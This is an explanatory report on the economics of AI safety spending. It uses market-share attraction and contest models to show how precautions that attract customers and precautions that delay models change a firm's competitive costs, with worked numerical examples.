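# Safety spending that attracts customers and safety spending that slows AI development: how each affects competition between AI firms

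## What are the two kinds of safety spending?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build large AI models and sell access to them. They compete on capability, price and how much customers trust the results. They also spend money, staff time and computing power on precautions, which are measures meant to reduce the chance or severity of harm from their AI.

AI firms can spend money on two kinds of safety precaution. One kind delays a model or weakens it, and the firm loses customers to rivals. The other kind makes the product more attractive to customers, so a firm that cared only about sales might pay for it anyway. How much a careful firm loses to its competitors depends a good deal on which kind it pays for.

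### A model that admits ignorance and a model that arrives late

A language model "hallucinates" when it produces a plausible falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers blame the way developers train and grade models. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score.

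Suppose a developer pays researchers to fix this. The work leads directly to revenue, because customers who rely on the answers find fewer invented facts, trust the product more, and keep paying. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made roughly this argument in a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026). Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which are risk-averse and don't want the company's model, Claude, to hallucinate more. Until recently, Amodei said, safety and sales were "100% in alignment".

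In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Chief executive Dario Amodei wanted the time to improve alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No particular incident prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

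Sales don't change in December, because the existing models stay on the market. The firm loses revenue later, during the weeks when the new model would have been on sale, and rivals may have newer models by then. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic had also held back a model earlier. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a Council on Foreign Relations event, Dario Amodei said the company delayed the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He thought this had "real commercial consequences". Daniela Amodei said of the more recent case that "the tension is about time". Customers would love to have a powerful new model, but the company has to tell them to wait while it works out the risks.

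### Three channels from a precaution to the firm's accounts

The plainest channel is the outlay: wages, computing bills, fees to outside testers. Buyers never see it and it does nothing to the product.

A second channel is lost capability, which results from delaying a model or from moving people or computing power from building it to securing it. The capability lost by making a model safer is called the safety tax, or alignment tax. It can be large even when the firm spends almost nothing. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that, alongside the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic pays their salaries either way, but it loses what they would otherwise have built.

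That makes the second channel hard to measure, since it depends on what the firm would otherwise have done. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Dario Amodei expected to recover some of the delay but far from all of it. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a user called Archimedes asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would use the computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. If so, the capability loss would be much smaller than six weeks' worth.

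The third channel is what buyers think of the product. They may pay more for a model they expect to be reliable, or choose it over an equally capable one, but only precautions they notice and care about have this effect. Precautions can attract job applicants in a similar way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Those companies then tend to become more interested in the practice. Amodei says customers sometimes have a similar effect. A precaution that attracts good engineers also recovers some capability, so the channels affect each other.

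A single precaution can have all three effects. Teaching a model to admit ignorance costs money, raises trust and lowers scores on the standard tests. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits it doesn't know. A law firm that has to check every citation will probably prefer the honest model, while a buyer who picks from the top of a leaderboard will prefer the one that guesses. Even a delay can have some benefit, since a bank might value the better security it made possible.

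### The share formula

Putting these channels on one scale takes a little algebra. Give each firm a single number for how strong its offer is, built from capability, perceived safety, price and anything else buyers weigh. Call it attraction, A. Then firm i's share of the market, p_i, is

$$p_i = \frac{A_i^{\,r}}{\sum_j A_j^{\,r}}$$

A firm's share is its attraction raised to the power r, divided by the sum of all firms' attractions, including its own, each raised to the power r. The exponent r, called decisiveness, is how strongly a lead in attraction turns into a lead in share.

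Suppose a market has two firms, with attractions of 120 and 100. If r is 1, the stronger firm gets 120/220, or 54.5% of the market. With the same 20% advantage, it gets 59.0% if r is 2 and 86% if r is 10. As r falls towards zero, the market approaches an even split whatever the firms do, and as r grows without limit, the stronger firm's share approaches 100%.

Economists use the same formula for contests such as advertising, lobbying, patent races and war, with p_i as the chance of winning a prize and effort in place of attraction. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, reviews several ways of deriving it, one of which helps explain r. Suppose each contestant's performance is its effort multiplied by a random amount of luck, and the best performance wins. If luck follows a particular probability distribution, the chance of winning is exactly the ratio above. A low r then means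 that the outcome depends much more on luck than on effort. Among AI products, r is presumably higher where customers can easily compare models and switch between them.

The two readings of p_i fit two kinds of competition. In a share contest, each firm's payoff is proportional to its market share, so the second-place firm still earns something. In a winner-take-all race, the first firm to reach a goal gets the whole prize. This changes the calculations considerably, as a later section shows.

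The formula doesn't include the outlay, which is subtracted from the firm's profit after customers have chosen, so a precaution can raise a firm's share and still lose it money. Cooper (1993) likewise warns marketing managers in *Market-Share Models* that maximizing share is not the same as maximizing profit. The next section derives the net marginal cost of safety, which is the outlay on one more unit of safety, minus the payoff that unit wins in competition or plus the payoff it loses.

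### Why a market should follow a ratio

One could simply assume the formula because it is convenient. There is a better reason, which marketing researchers worked out in the 1970s. Little and Bell (1973), in *Assumptions for a Market Share Theorem*, start from four assumptions about a group of customers:

- No seller has negative attraction.
- The attraction of a set of sellers is the sum of their separate attractions.
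- Equal attraction means equal share.
- Share changes smoothly with attraction, without jumps.

If one rule is to cover every possible set of sellers, it has to be this: share equals attraction divided by total attraction.

A numerical example shows how the proof works. If five sellers each have an attraction of 20, for a total of 100, each gets a fifth of the market, because equal attraction means equal share. If one seller with an attraction of 60 replaces three of them, the other two still have 20 out of 100 each, so they still get a fifth each. Shares must add up to one, so the big seller gets three fifths, which equals its share of total attraction. The same argument works for any fraction, and because market share changes smoothly with attraction, the result also holds for values between fractions.

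Bell, Keeney and Little published the theorem in 1975 with a different set of axioms, which Cooper restates. Three are uncontroversial, but the fourth has drawn a lot of criticism. It requires a seller that becomes more attractive to take customers from all the others in proportion to their size. Real markets often don't behave like that. Cooper's example is breakfast cereal, where one brand of corn flakes competes more with other corn flakes than with wheat flakes. In AI, a coding assistant that becomes more reliable presumably takes more business from other coding assistants than from chatbots that people use for company.

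Little and Bell's paper contains a partial remedy, which is to divide customers into groups, apply the formula within each, and average the results, weighted by each group's share of total sales. This also handles precautions that please some buyers and annoy others. Suppose two firms start with attraction 100 in every group, and r is 1. One firm then trains its model to reply "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. Its attraction rises to 120 among buyers who check the answers and falls to 80 among buyers who go by test scores, so its share becomes 54.5% in the first group and 44.4% in the second. If the first group accounts for 60% of sales, the firm's share of the whole market rises from 50% to 50.5%, but if that group accounts for 40%, the firm's share falls to 48.5%.

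The theorem describes how buyers split between sellers, given that they buy from someone, so it doesn't cover whether safer AI would bring new customers into the market. In the formula above, A raised to the power r plays the role of the theorem's attraction, but the theorem doesn't fix the value of r. Little and Bell acknowledge that they derived "mathematical rules of the game", and that anyone who squares an input that should be cubed will get the wrong shares.

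The power comes from a further assumption, scale invariance, under which nobody's chances change if every contestant multiplies its effort by the same factor. For AI firms, this assumption is plausible as a first approximation, but probably no more than that.

Using the ratio to study rivalry has some practical support. *Strategic Implications of Market Share Attraction Models* treats the ratio as a game between firms and finds that the implications agree with earlier empirical research in marketing and business policy. Cooper reports that versions of the ratio model forecast only marginally better than simpler models. The case for the ratio rests more on its logic. Shares can't go negative, they add up to one, and every firm's result depends on what the others do.

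### Several inputs, one of which hurts

So far this report has treated a firm's attraction as a single number, though many inputs contribute to it. Rai and Sarin (2007), in *Generalized Contest Success Functions*, extend the contest formula to multiple inputs. Each contestant has a list of inputs, some of which, such as talent, it may be unable to change during the contest. A formula combines these inputs into one quantity, "effective investment", and the ratio of effective investments determines each contestant's chance of winning. The formula can differ between contestants. It might be a weighted sum of the inputs, or a product with each input raised to some power.

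This is nearly what a model of AI safety needs, with capability work and precautions as separate inputs. But one of Rai and Sarin's axioms requires a contestant's chance of winning to rise with each input, which excludes precautions that slow a firm down. The requirement is standard. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) imposes it on contests with a single kind of effort, as the condition that makes effort matter at all. It is reasonable for advertising budgets and training hours, since nobody would choose an input that lowered their chance of winning. A firm that delays a training run does lower its chance of winning, for reasons outside the contest.

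The ratio still holds if this axiom is dropped for one input, but more of that input then lowers attraction. Rai and Sarin's proof derives the ratio from their other axioms and uses this one only at the end, to show that effective investment rises with every input. Marketing models have always included a similar input, price, which normally puts buyers off as it rises.

The formula can then account for precautions with two numbers. The perceived-quality effect, q, is the proportional rise in attraction from one unit of a precaution that buyers notice and value. Capability drag, d, is the proportional fall in attraction from one unit of a precaution that delays or weakens the model. Subtracting a fixed amount for each precaution, rather than a proportion, could make a weak firm's attraction negative, and the formula would stop making sense.

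The firm with attraction 120 again faces a rival with 100, and q and d are both 5%. When r is 1, a unit of the precaution that customers value raises the firm's attraction to 126 and its share from 54.5% to 55.8%. A unit of the precaution that slows the model lowers attraction to 114 and share to 53.3%. When r is 2, the firm starts with a share of 59.0%, which the first precaution raises to 61.4% and the second lowers to 56.5%. Raising decisiveness, r, from 1 to 2 therefore roughly doubles both the gain from the first precaution and the loss from the second. A precaution that had both effects would leave the firm's share almost unchanged, and the firm would still have to pay for it.

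Most developers buy both kinds. The safety mix, m, is the fraction of a firm's safety spending that goes to precautions that raise perceived quality, which customers reward. m is 1 if the firm buys only these precautions and 0 if it buys none of them.

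## What does extra safety cost a firm competing for market share?

In the example below, a $50 million precaution costs a firm $125 million in total if it slows the firm's model down. If customers notice the precaution and like it, the firm gains $50 million overall.

### How one unit of safety changes market share

This derivation is original to this report and uses only the standard share formula and basic calculus. It starts with a firm that buys one more unit of safety while its rivals change nothing.

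It helps to lump the rivals together. Bell, Keeney and Little (1974), in *A Market Share Theorem*, proved that a seller's share depends only on its own attraction and the total, so the firm can treat everyone else as one big competitor. Raise each rival's attraction to the power r, add up the results and call the sum R. The firm's share is then

$$p = \frac{A^{\,r}}{A^{\,r} + R}$$

Next, switch from shares to odds. A firm with 60% of the market has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. In general the odds are p/(1−p), which here equals A^r divided by R. Taking logarithms gives

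$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = r\,\ln A - \ln R$$

The log of the odds plotted against the log of attraction is a straight line with slope r, so a 1% rise in attraction raises the log of the odds by about 0.01r, whatever share the firm starts with. *Dividing the Spoils* (2026), a theoretical paper on contests between teams, relies on the same property.

Differentiating the left-hand side shows that a small change in share, Δp, changes the log of the odds by Δp divided by p(1−p). So the change in share is r·p(1−p) times the proportional change in attraction. The p appears because a given percentage improvement adds more attraction to a big firm than to a small one, and the 1−p appears because a firm can only win customers it doesn't already have.

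All that remains is the proportional change in attraction. A fraction m of the unit goes to precautions that raise perceived quality, and adds mq. The rest goes to precautions that delay or weaken the model, and takes away (1−m)d. Therefore

$$\Delta p \approx r\,p(1-p)\,[\,mq-(1-m)d\,]$$

Let V be what the whole market is worth to its sellers, and c the outlay on one unit of safety. The net marginal cost of safety is

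$$c - V\,r\,p(1-p)\,[\,mq-(1-m)d\,]$$

V should be profit before safety spending but after the cost of serving customers. If a market brings in $20 billion and sellers spend half of it on computing power to answer queries, V is $10 billion. Profit margins therefore matter as much as sales. When a firm's margins are thin, its profit changes little whether a precaution attracts customers or drives them away. Monahan (1987), in *The Structure of Equilibria in Market Share Attraction Models*, likewise made gross margins one of the factors that determine how two rivals allocate their competitive effort.

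### Two equal firms in a $10 billion market

Suppose two equal firms share a market worth $10 billion a year. A unit of safety costs $50 million. A unit spent entirely on precautions that buyers value raises a firm's attraction by 4%, and a unit spent entirely on precautions that slow the model lowers it by 3%. These numbers are illustrative, and later sections cover what researchers have measured.

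Each firm has half the market, so p(1−p) is a quarter. When r is 1, a unit of safety that raises perceived quality wins the firm 1% of the market (a quarter of 4%), worth $100 million. The unit costs $50 million, so its net marginal cost is −$50 million, meaning the firm makes money. A unit that slows the model loses the firm 0.75% of the market, or $75 million. Adding the $50 million outlay brings its net marginal cost to $125 million.

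When r is 2, the shifts in market share double but the firm's outlay stays the same. The unit of safety that attracts customers now costs −$150 million, which is a net gain for the firm, and the unit that slows development costs $200 million.

Most safety programmes fall somewhere in between:

| Fraction of the unit that raises perceived quality (m) | Net marginal cost, r = 1 | Net marginal cost, r = 2 |
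|---|---|---|
| 0% | $125 million | $200 million |
| 30% | $72.5 million | $95 million |
| 43% | $50 million | $50 million |
| 60% | $20 million | −$10 million |
| 80% | −$15 million | −$80 million |
| 100% | −$50 million | −$150 million |

### The mix at which safety pays for itself

Somewhere in each column the cost crosses zero. To find the crossing point, write K for V·r·p(1−p), which is the profit a firm would gain if its attraction rose by 100% and the formula still held at that size. K is $2.5 billion when r is 1 and $5 billion when r is 2. Setting the net marginal cost to zero and solving for m gives the break-even mix:

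$$m^* = \frac{d + c/K}{q + d}$$

When r is 1, c/K is 2%, so m* is 5% divided by 7%, or about 71%. When r is 2, c/K falls to 1% and m* is about 57%. A firm that spends more than a fraction m* of its safety budget on precautions customers value makes a profit on the whole programme, including the part that slows the firm down.

There may be no mix that covers its cost. If r is 0.5, K is $1.25 billion and m* is exactly 100%, so a unit breaks even only if it consists entirely of precautions that customers like. If r is lower, every mix loses money because too few customers switch to the safer product, even though they still prefer it.

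### Decisiveness makes safety cheaper or dearer, depending on the mix

The table's 43% row has the same figure in both columns because, at that mix, the gain in perceived quality exactly cancels the lost capability. The firm pays its $50 million and its market share doesn't change. In general, this mix is d/(q + d), which here is 3/7.

A more decisive contest lowers the cost of safety above 43% and raises it below that point. The Decisiveness parameter, r, multiplies the whole effect on market share, whether good or bad, but does not change the outlay.

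*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls a contest with r above 1 "rich-rewarding", because the stronger side's chance of winning exceeds its share of the resources, and a contest with r below 1 "poor-rewarding".

On the figures here, fiercer competition hurts a careful firm if its safety programme has m below 43% and helps it if m is higher. People often worry about the harm, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard example, in which a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing share to less cautious competitors.

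There probably isn't a single value of r for the AI market. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models and can switch between them. The paper describes these buyers as the segment most sensitive to price and capability. Large companies that have tested a particular model inside their own systems probably switch models more slowly.

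The buyers who switch most readily may also care least about safety, and market-wide averages can then understate what safety costs the firm. Suppose developers and large companies each account for half of the $10 billion. Among developers, r is 2, q is 1% and d is 5%. Among large companies, r is 1, q is 7% and d is 1%. The averages for q and d are still 4% and 3%. A unit of safety split evenly between the two kinds of precaution loses the firm $50 million among developers and gains it $37.5 million among large companies, so its net marginal cost is $62.5 million. Using the market-wide averages in the formula, with r at 1.5, would give $31.25 million, half the correct figure.

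### Why would a firm buy a mix at all?

A firm that cared only about profit and could choose freely would buy the precautions that customers reward and skip the ones that slow it down. In the example with r at 1, it would earn a $50 million profit on the first unit and buy another. Each further unit would presumably raise attraction by less as the firm ran out of good ideas. Once q had fallen to 2%, the next unit would bring in $50 million, which would only cover its cost, so the firm would stop.

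Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner published the older version of this rule in 1954. In their model, a single seller buys advertising until the profit on the extra sales from one more advertisement just covers its price. They applied similar reasoning to quality. Gradoz (2024), in *Introducing a Quality Variable in the Theory of Product Differentiation*, points out that their notion of quality was narrow. All consumers appreciate it, it has a single dimension, the firm can vary it smoothly, and raising it increases the cost of each unit sold.

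Precautions that raise perceived quality fit this description fairly well, except that much of their cost is research, which a firm pays for once however many customers it has. Precautions that delay the model don't fit, because buyers dislike their effect on the product. Under the Dorfman–Steiner rule, a seller would spend nothing on them.

So the mix of safety spending that attracts customers and safety spending that slows development matters most when a firm can't buy the profitable part alone. Sometimes the technology makes the two parts inseparable. When a model admits ignorance, for example, the same change in behaviour increases trust and lowers test scores, so the developer can't get the trust without the lower scores.

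A law can also link safety spending that attracts customers to safety spending that slows development. Suppose a regulator requires outside testing before release and makes firms publish the results. Testing takes time, so the firm loses market share, but some buyers will value the published results. Reputation might link the two kinds of spending in a similar way. A company that sells itself as careful may have to accept an occasional delay, because customers who found out that it had skipped every inconvenient precaution might stop trusting its other precautions.

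When r is 1, an evenly split unit costs $37.5 million, compared with $125 million for a unit that only slows the model. If the technology is such that the two halves can't be separated, that saving is real, because the firm couldn't have had the benefit of the popular half otherwise. But if a law requires both halves and the firm would have bought the popular half anyway, that half's benefit doesn't reduce the cost of the law. The law's extra cost is then the full $62.5 million for the half-unit the firm would have skipped.

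The same problem arises for a firm that has already bought every precaution customers reward. Once q falls to 2%, the break-even mix rises to 100%, so the next unit loses money if it includes any precaution that slows the model. A break-even mix of 71% therefore applies to a firm that still has popular precautions left to buy, or one that can only get them as part of a package.

Karnani's *Strategic Implications of Market Share Attraction Models* (1985) extends the analysis from one firm's choice to every firm's. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm could do better by changing only its own. In equilibrium, any precaution that a firm buys freely, and can buy in small amounts, must have a net marginal cost of zero. Otherwise the firm would do better by buying slightly more or slightly less.

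An equilibrium like this may not exist when contests are very decisive. In the standard contest studied in *Dividing the Spoils*, an r of 1 or less guarantees exactly one equilibrium in which both sides make an effort. The figures above for r = 2 are still the correct marginal costs for a firm with half the market, but they don't show that two rivals would settle at that split.

### Very large and very small firms

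The factor p(1−p) is largest when a firm has half the market, and shrinks towards zero as the firm's share approaches 0% or 100%. At a share of 10% or 90%, it is 0.09, a bit over a third of its peak.

With r still at 1 and the outlay still $50 million, a unit of safety spending that raises perceived quality now brings a firm with 10% of the market only $36 million, for a net cost of $14 million. A unit that slows the model loses the firm $27 million on top of the outlay, for a total cost of $77 million. For a firm with 1% of the market, the net costs are about $46 million and $53 million, so the two kinds of safety spending have similar costs, both close to the outlay itself.

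Safety spending that attracts customers recovers its cost only if the firm's market share is between about 15% and 85%. When r is 2, the range widens to between about 7% and 93%. Outside the range, no mix of this spending and safety spending that slows development breaks even.

A small firm and a dominant one both gain little market share from a 4% improvement, but for different reasons. The small firm has plenty of customers to win but too little appeal to win many of them, while the dominant firm has hardly any left to win. The dominant firm also has little to fear from rivals when it slows down, so a dominant AI company could delay a model without losing much market share.

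Both firms gain $36 million, but the gain is a larger fraction of the smaller firm's income. The firm with 10% of the market earns $1 billion before safety spending, so the gain is 3.6% of its income. For the firm with 90%, which earns $9 billion, it is 0.4%. The $50 million outlay is also a larger fraction of the smaller firm's income, at 5% compared with about half a percent for the larger firm. According to Cooper, the percentage response of a firm's market share in this kind of model is proportional to 1−p, where p is that share, so the response shrinks as the firm approaches the whole market.

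All this assumes that a unit of safety costs the same whatever the firm's size. That seems about right for research on hallucination, since a better training method costs the same to invent whether a million people use it or a hundred million. But a safety filter that runs on every query costs a firm with a tenth of the customers roughly a tenth as much, so a small firm could do rather well with precautions of that sort.

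Fixed costs can also keep small firms out of the market. In *Minimum Market Share* (1983), Karnani analysed a market with differentiated products, marketing and economies of scale, and found that in equilibrium every firm has either no share or a share above some threshold. A large fixed safety cost would add to the economies of scale, so the threshold would probably rise if all firms had to pay it.

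### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is a straight-line approximation, so it's accurate only for small changes. In the example, a 4% rise in attraction gains exactly $98 million, against the formula's $100 million, and a 3% fall loses $76 million, against $75 million. Even ten popular units bought together bring in $968 million, where the formula gives $1 billion. The formula could be less accurate for a delay that takes a company's model from the front of the field to the back, since many buyers might leave at once.

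Treating q as constant is harder to defend. If every unit raises attraction by the same 4%, a firm with less than half the market gains more from each unit than from the one before, because p(1−p) is still rising. Cooper reports that Gruca and Sudharshan noticed this problem in 1991 in advertising models built the same way, where the best plan for a firm below half the market is to spend as much as possible. They recommended a version with diminishing returns, in which attraction rises by a fixed percentage for each fixed percentage rise in spending, instead of for each fixed number of dollars. Cooper was less troubled, and suggested that it might really be best for a firm to spend heavily until it has half the market. Diminishing returns seem much more likely for safety, because the tenth improvement to a model's honesty will probably impress buyers less than the first.

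Effects also last for different lengths of time. In the example, both implicitly last a year. If a delay hurts the firm for only three months, the $75 million loss drops to about $19 million. If a reputation for reliability lasts two years, the $100 million gain doubles. Anyone using the formula on a real precaution would have to estimate how long each effect lasts, and those estimates could easily matter more than the choice between r = 1 and r = 2.

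The formula also holds the size of the market fixed. Bell and colleagues suggested modelling total sales separately, as a function of total attraction. A seller's extra sales then come partly from a bigger market and partly from a bigger share of it. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that some new models on OpenRouter mainly attract new users, while others mainly take demand from competing models. Many applications also use several models at once, so one firm can gain a customer without another losing one.

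If a precaution expands the market, the firm also gets its share of the expansion. Suppose better safety persuades some hospitals to start using AI, which raises the market's value by 1%, or $100 million. A firm with half the market gains an extra $50 million, and its rival gains the same amount without paying for the precaution.

Growth can reverse the effect of new competitors too. In *Multinomial Logit Market Share Models*, Basuroy and Nguyen (1998) analysed a formula similar to the ratio formula. They found that existing firms cut their marketing when a new brand enters a market of fixed size, whereas firms tend to spend more when the market expands. The safety formula gives similar results. If a third equal firm joins the first two, each has a third of the market, and with r at 1 the popular precaution brings in $89 million instead of $100 million. If the new firm also enlarges the market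 to $12 billion, the precaution brings in $107 million.

The net marginal cost counts only the firm's own gains and losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties. The formula would give the same figure for a precaution that costs its developer $125 million whether it prevented damage worth many times that or almost none. The formula applies only to a share contest. A later section works out the same example as a winner-take-all race, where the answers are different.

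Real rivals would probably respond to a firm's safety spending, though the analysis so far has assumed they don't. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competition over safety leads firms to invest more in it, and a firm that makes money from a popular precaution should expect rivals to copy it.

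## What happens when rivals match each other's safety spending?

Once a rival copies a popular precaution, neither firm has an advantage, though each has spent $50 million.

### Both firms buy the same unit

Suppose r is 1 and the two equal firms from the last section both buy the unit that customers like. Each firm's attraction rises from 100 to 104, and each still has half the market, since 104 is half of the total of 208. The products are safer, but neither firm has gained customers.

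The table shows how one firm's annual profit changes, compared with neither firm buying anything:

| | Only this firm buys | Only its rival buys | Both buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution that attracts customers | +$50 million | −$100 million | −$50 million |
| Precaution that slows the model | −$125 million | +$75 million | −$50 million |

Neither firm would drop the popular precaution, because if its rival kept it, the firm that dropped it would save $50 million but lose $100 million in business. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by buying the precaution whatever its rival does, yet both end up poorer than if neither had bought it.

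Matching each other's safety spending is a nuisance for the firms, but the public gets safer products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's aim similarly, as a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety.

Decisiveness (r) has no effect once both firms have bought the precaution. When r is 2, being the only firm without it costs $200 million instead of $100 million, but if both firms have it, each still loses $50 million.

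If rivals copy very quickly, firms could be discouraged from some safety spending that slower copying would reward. When a rival takes six months to catch up, the firm that goes first gets $50 million in extra business, which just covers what it spent. If the rival could copy within weeks, the first firm would lose money, and both might prefer to wait.

### Matched delays

The incentives are reversed for a precaution that slows the model. Delaying costs a firm much less if its rival also delays, but if only one firm delays, the other can gain $75 million by continuing. Without an agreement, both firms would buy the precaution that attracts customers and neither would delay. A later section covers agreements that might hold them to a delay.

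Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds the same cancellation in a model of AI developers competing for commercial leadership. A developer's odds against a rival depend only on the gap between their arrival dates, so if everyone arrives a month later, nobody's odds change. Gan's formula is equivalent to the share formula if each month of delay lowers attraction by a fixed percentage.

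In Gan's main example, which has three developers, one that delays by a month while the others don't loses about 2.75% of its expected payoff, ignoring any change in the risk of catastrophe. Of that loss, 2.5 percentage points come from a lower chance of winning and 0.25 from receiving the payoff later. If all three delay by a month, each loses only the 0.25%, so the loss from delaying alone is eleven times as large. This ratio is illustrative, because Gan chose how strongly arrival dates affect the odds of winning so that the model would reproduce an assumed speed of racing.

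A matched delay can cost firms more than interest if better AI models enlarge the market. In the economic model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but an equal advance by both raises both firms' profits. Each firm therefore loses some growth in a joint pause, though less than if it paused alone. Suppose a new generation of AI models would enlarge the $10 billion market to $12 billion a year. If both firms delay by six weeks and never recover the additional sales they would have made in that time, each loses about $115 million, even though their market shares don't change.

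Any firm that doesn't join will also gain customers. In the formula for a lone delay, the loss in share was r·p(1−p)d for a unit that only slows the model. When several firms delay together, it becomes

$$r\,p\,(1-J)\,d$$

where J is the combined market share of all the firms that delay. If a firm with 40% of the market delays alone, it loses $72 million in business. If firms with 80% of the market between them delay, including this one, its loss falls to $24 million.

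The outsiders might be Chinese companies. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. A joint American delay of six weeks would leave most of that lead intact. But Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. During a slowdown that long, firms outside the agreement could overtake those inside it, and a small fixed d would badly understate the loss.

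### When safety also saves money

In the share formula, safety only moves customers between firms, but some precautions also reduce a firm's own costs. For example, preventing a travel agency's chatbot from giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking may protect the agency's reputation.

Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* builds that saving into a model of competition. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and the provider doesn't. Accidents become rarer as the provider and the firms train the model on more safety data. Events happen in this order:

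1. The provider chooses how much safety data to use.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for the model.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until buyers take all of it.

The expected accident cost on each sale is b/k^β, where k is the total safety data behind a firm's model. The number b sets the size of the accident cost, and β sets how quickly that cost falls as data accumulates. Let λ be the price of a unit of data, and let S be the profit a firm loses when its cost per sale rises by one dollar. (Tsoy writes A for S, but A already stands for attraction.) The firm wants to minimise accident losses plus spending on data:

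$$\frac{S\,b}{k^{\beta}} + \lambda k$$

It should keep adding data until the next unit saves exactly what it costs, which gives

$$k = \left(\frac{\beta\, b\, S}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

This target is for the total amount of data, so the firm subtracts what the provider's training has already contributed and buys the rest. If β is 0.5, the exponent is two thirds, so doubling the cost of accidents raises the target by only about 59%, because each extra unit of data prevents fewer accidents than the one before.

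### Why firms invest more than suits the industry

A safer firm has lower costs on each sale, so it sells more, which pushes down the prices its rivals can charge. Part of its profit therefore comes from its rivals. A single owner of all the firms would invest less in safety than competing firms do, because that part of the profit would only be a transfer between the owner's own firms.

The share of a firm's gain from safety that comes from its rival depends on how similar their products are. Tsoy measures this similarity with substitutability, γ, which is close to 0 for unrelated products and close to 1 for nearly identical ones. For two firms, S is 2/(2−γ) times its value for the industry as a whole. If γ is 0.8, the factor is 1.67, so 40 cents of every dollar a firm gains from safety comes from its rival.

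With β at 0.5, each firm's target is 41% above the level that would maximise industry profit, because 1.67 raised to the power two thirds is 1.41. If γ were only 0.4, the target would be 16% above that level.

Buyers gain too, because lower costs lead to lower prices and more sales. Tsoy defines market welfare as the buyers' benefit plus the industry's profit. The investment that maximises market welfare is higher than the industry's preferred level. In this example, the firms invest an amount between the two, about 8% below the level that maximises market welfare.

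With N firms, investment exceeds the welfare level too when

$$\gamma^2(N-1) + \gamma > 2$$

This condition never holds with two firms, because γ is below 1. It holds with three firms if γ is above about 0.78, and with ten firms if γ is above about 0.42.

If a third firm joins the example and γ stays at 0.8, investment exceeds the industry's preferred level by 76%, up from 41%, and exceeds the welfare level by about 1%. But each firm's own target falls by about 10%, because it now sells less and has fewer accidents to prevent. Competition can therefore make firms overspend by the industry's standard even though each spends less than before.

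That may explain part of the apparent conflict with the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). It warned that firms in highly competitive markets tend to under-invest in safety when fixed costs are high, marginal costs are low and network effects are strong. The report said general-purpose AI meets these conditions but acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

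Market welfare in Tsoy's main results also leaves out any harm that accidents do to consumers. Including that harm could raise or lower the best level of safety investment, depending on which of two effects is larger. Safety investment helps consumers by preventing accidents, but a safer firm also sells more, and the extra sales bring more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

### The provider's share of the gain

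The provider's safety training improves every firm's model at once, so it can often work on the firms' shared problems more cheaply than they can. But it has to pay for the training before it negotiates fees, and it then gets only part of the gain through bargaining.

Suppose the provider gets half of the gain through a flat subscription fee, and its data transfers imperfectly to the firms' tasks, so that any amount is worth only its square root in a firm's own data (100 units are worth 10). As long as the firms are still adding their own data, the provider uses only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately, and Tsoy finds that they don't make the extra payment.

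The firms make up the difference with their own data, so the final product can be just as safe. But the industry pays more for it, because every travel agency has to collect examples that the provider could have collected once. If it would have been best for the provider to train the model beyond the firms' own targets, the product also ends up less safe than it should be.

### Which precautions the result covers

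The competitors in this model are downstream firms such as travel agencies, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI are providers. Tsoy sketches a version with several providers, in which fees fall and safety investment stays the same. But in that version, providers and customers pair up before anyone invests in safety, so a provider can't use safety to win customers from another. The finding about overspending applies to AI developers only to the extent that they, like the downstream firms, sell competing products and pay for their own accidents.

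The model also assumes that more safety data never makes the product less useful, which in this report's terms means that capability drag, d, is zero. Tsoy argues that a cost-minimising firm has already chosen its balance between caution and helpfulness, so more data only helps it hit that balance more precisely. That seems fair for a chatbot that gives bad advice about refunds, but it doesn't describe a six-week delay or moving engineers from building a model to securing it.

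The model also excludes catastrophic risks. It covers smaller errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, whose costs fall at least partly on the firm. Every precaution in the model can therefore raise a firm's profit, at least at first.

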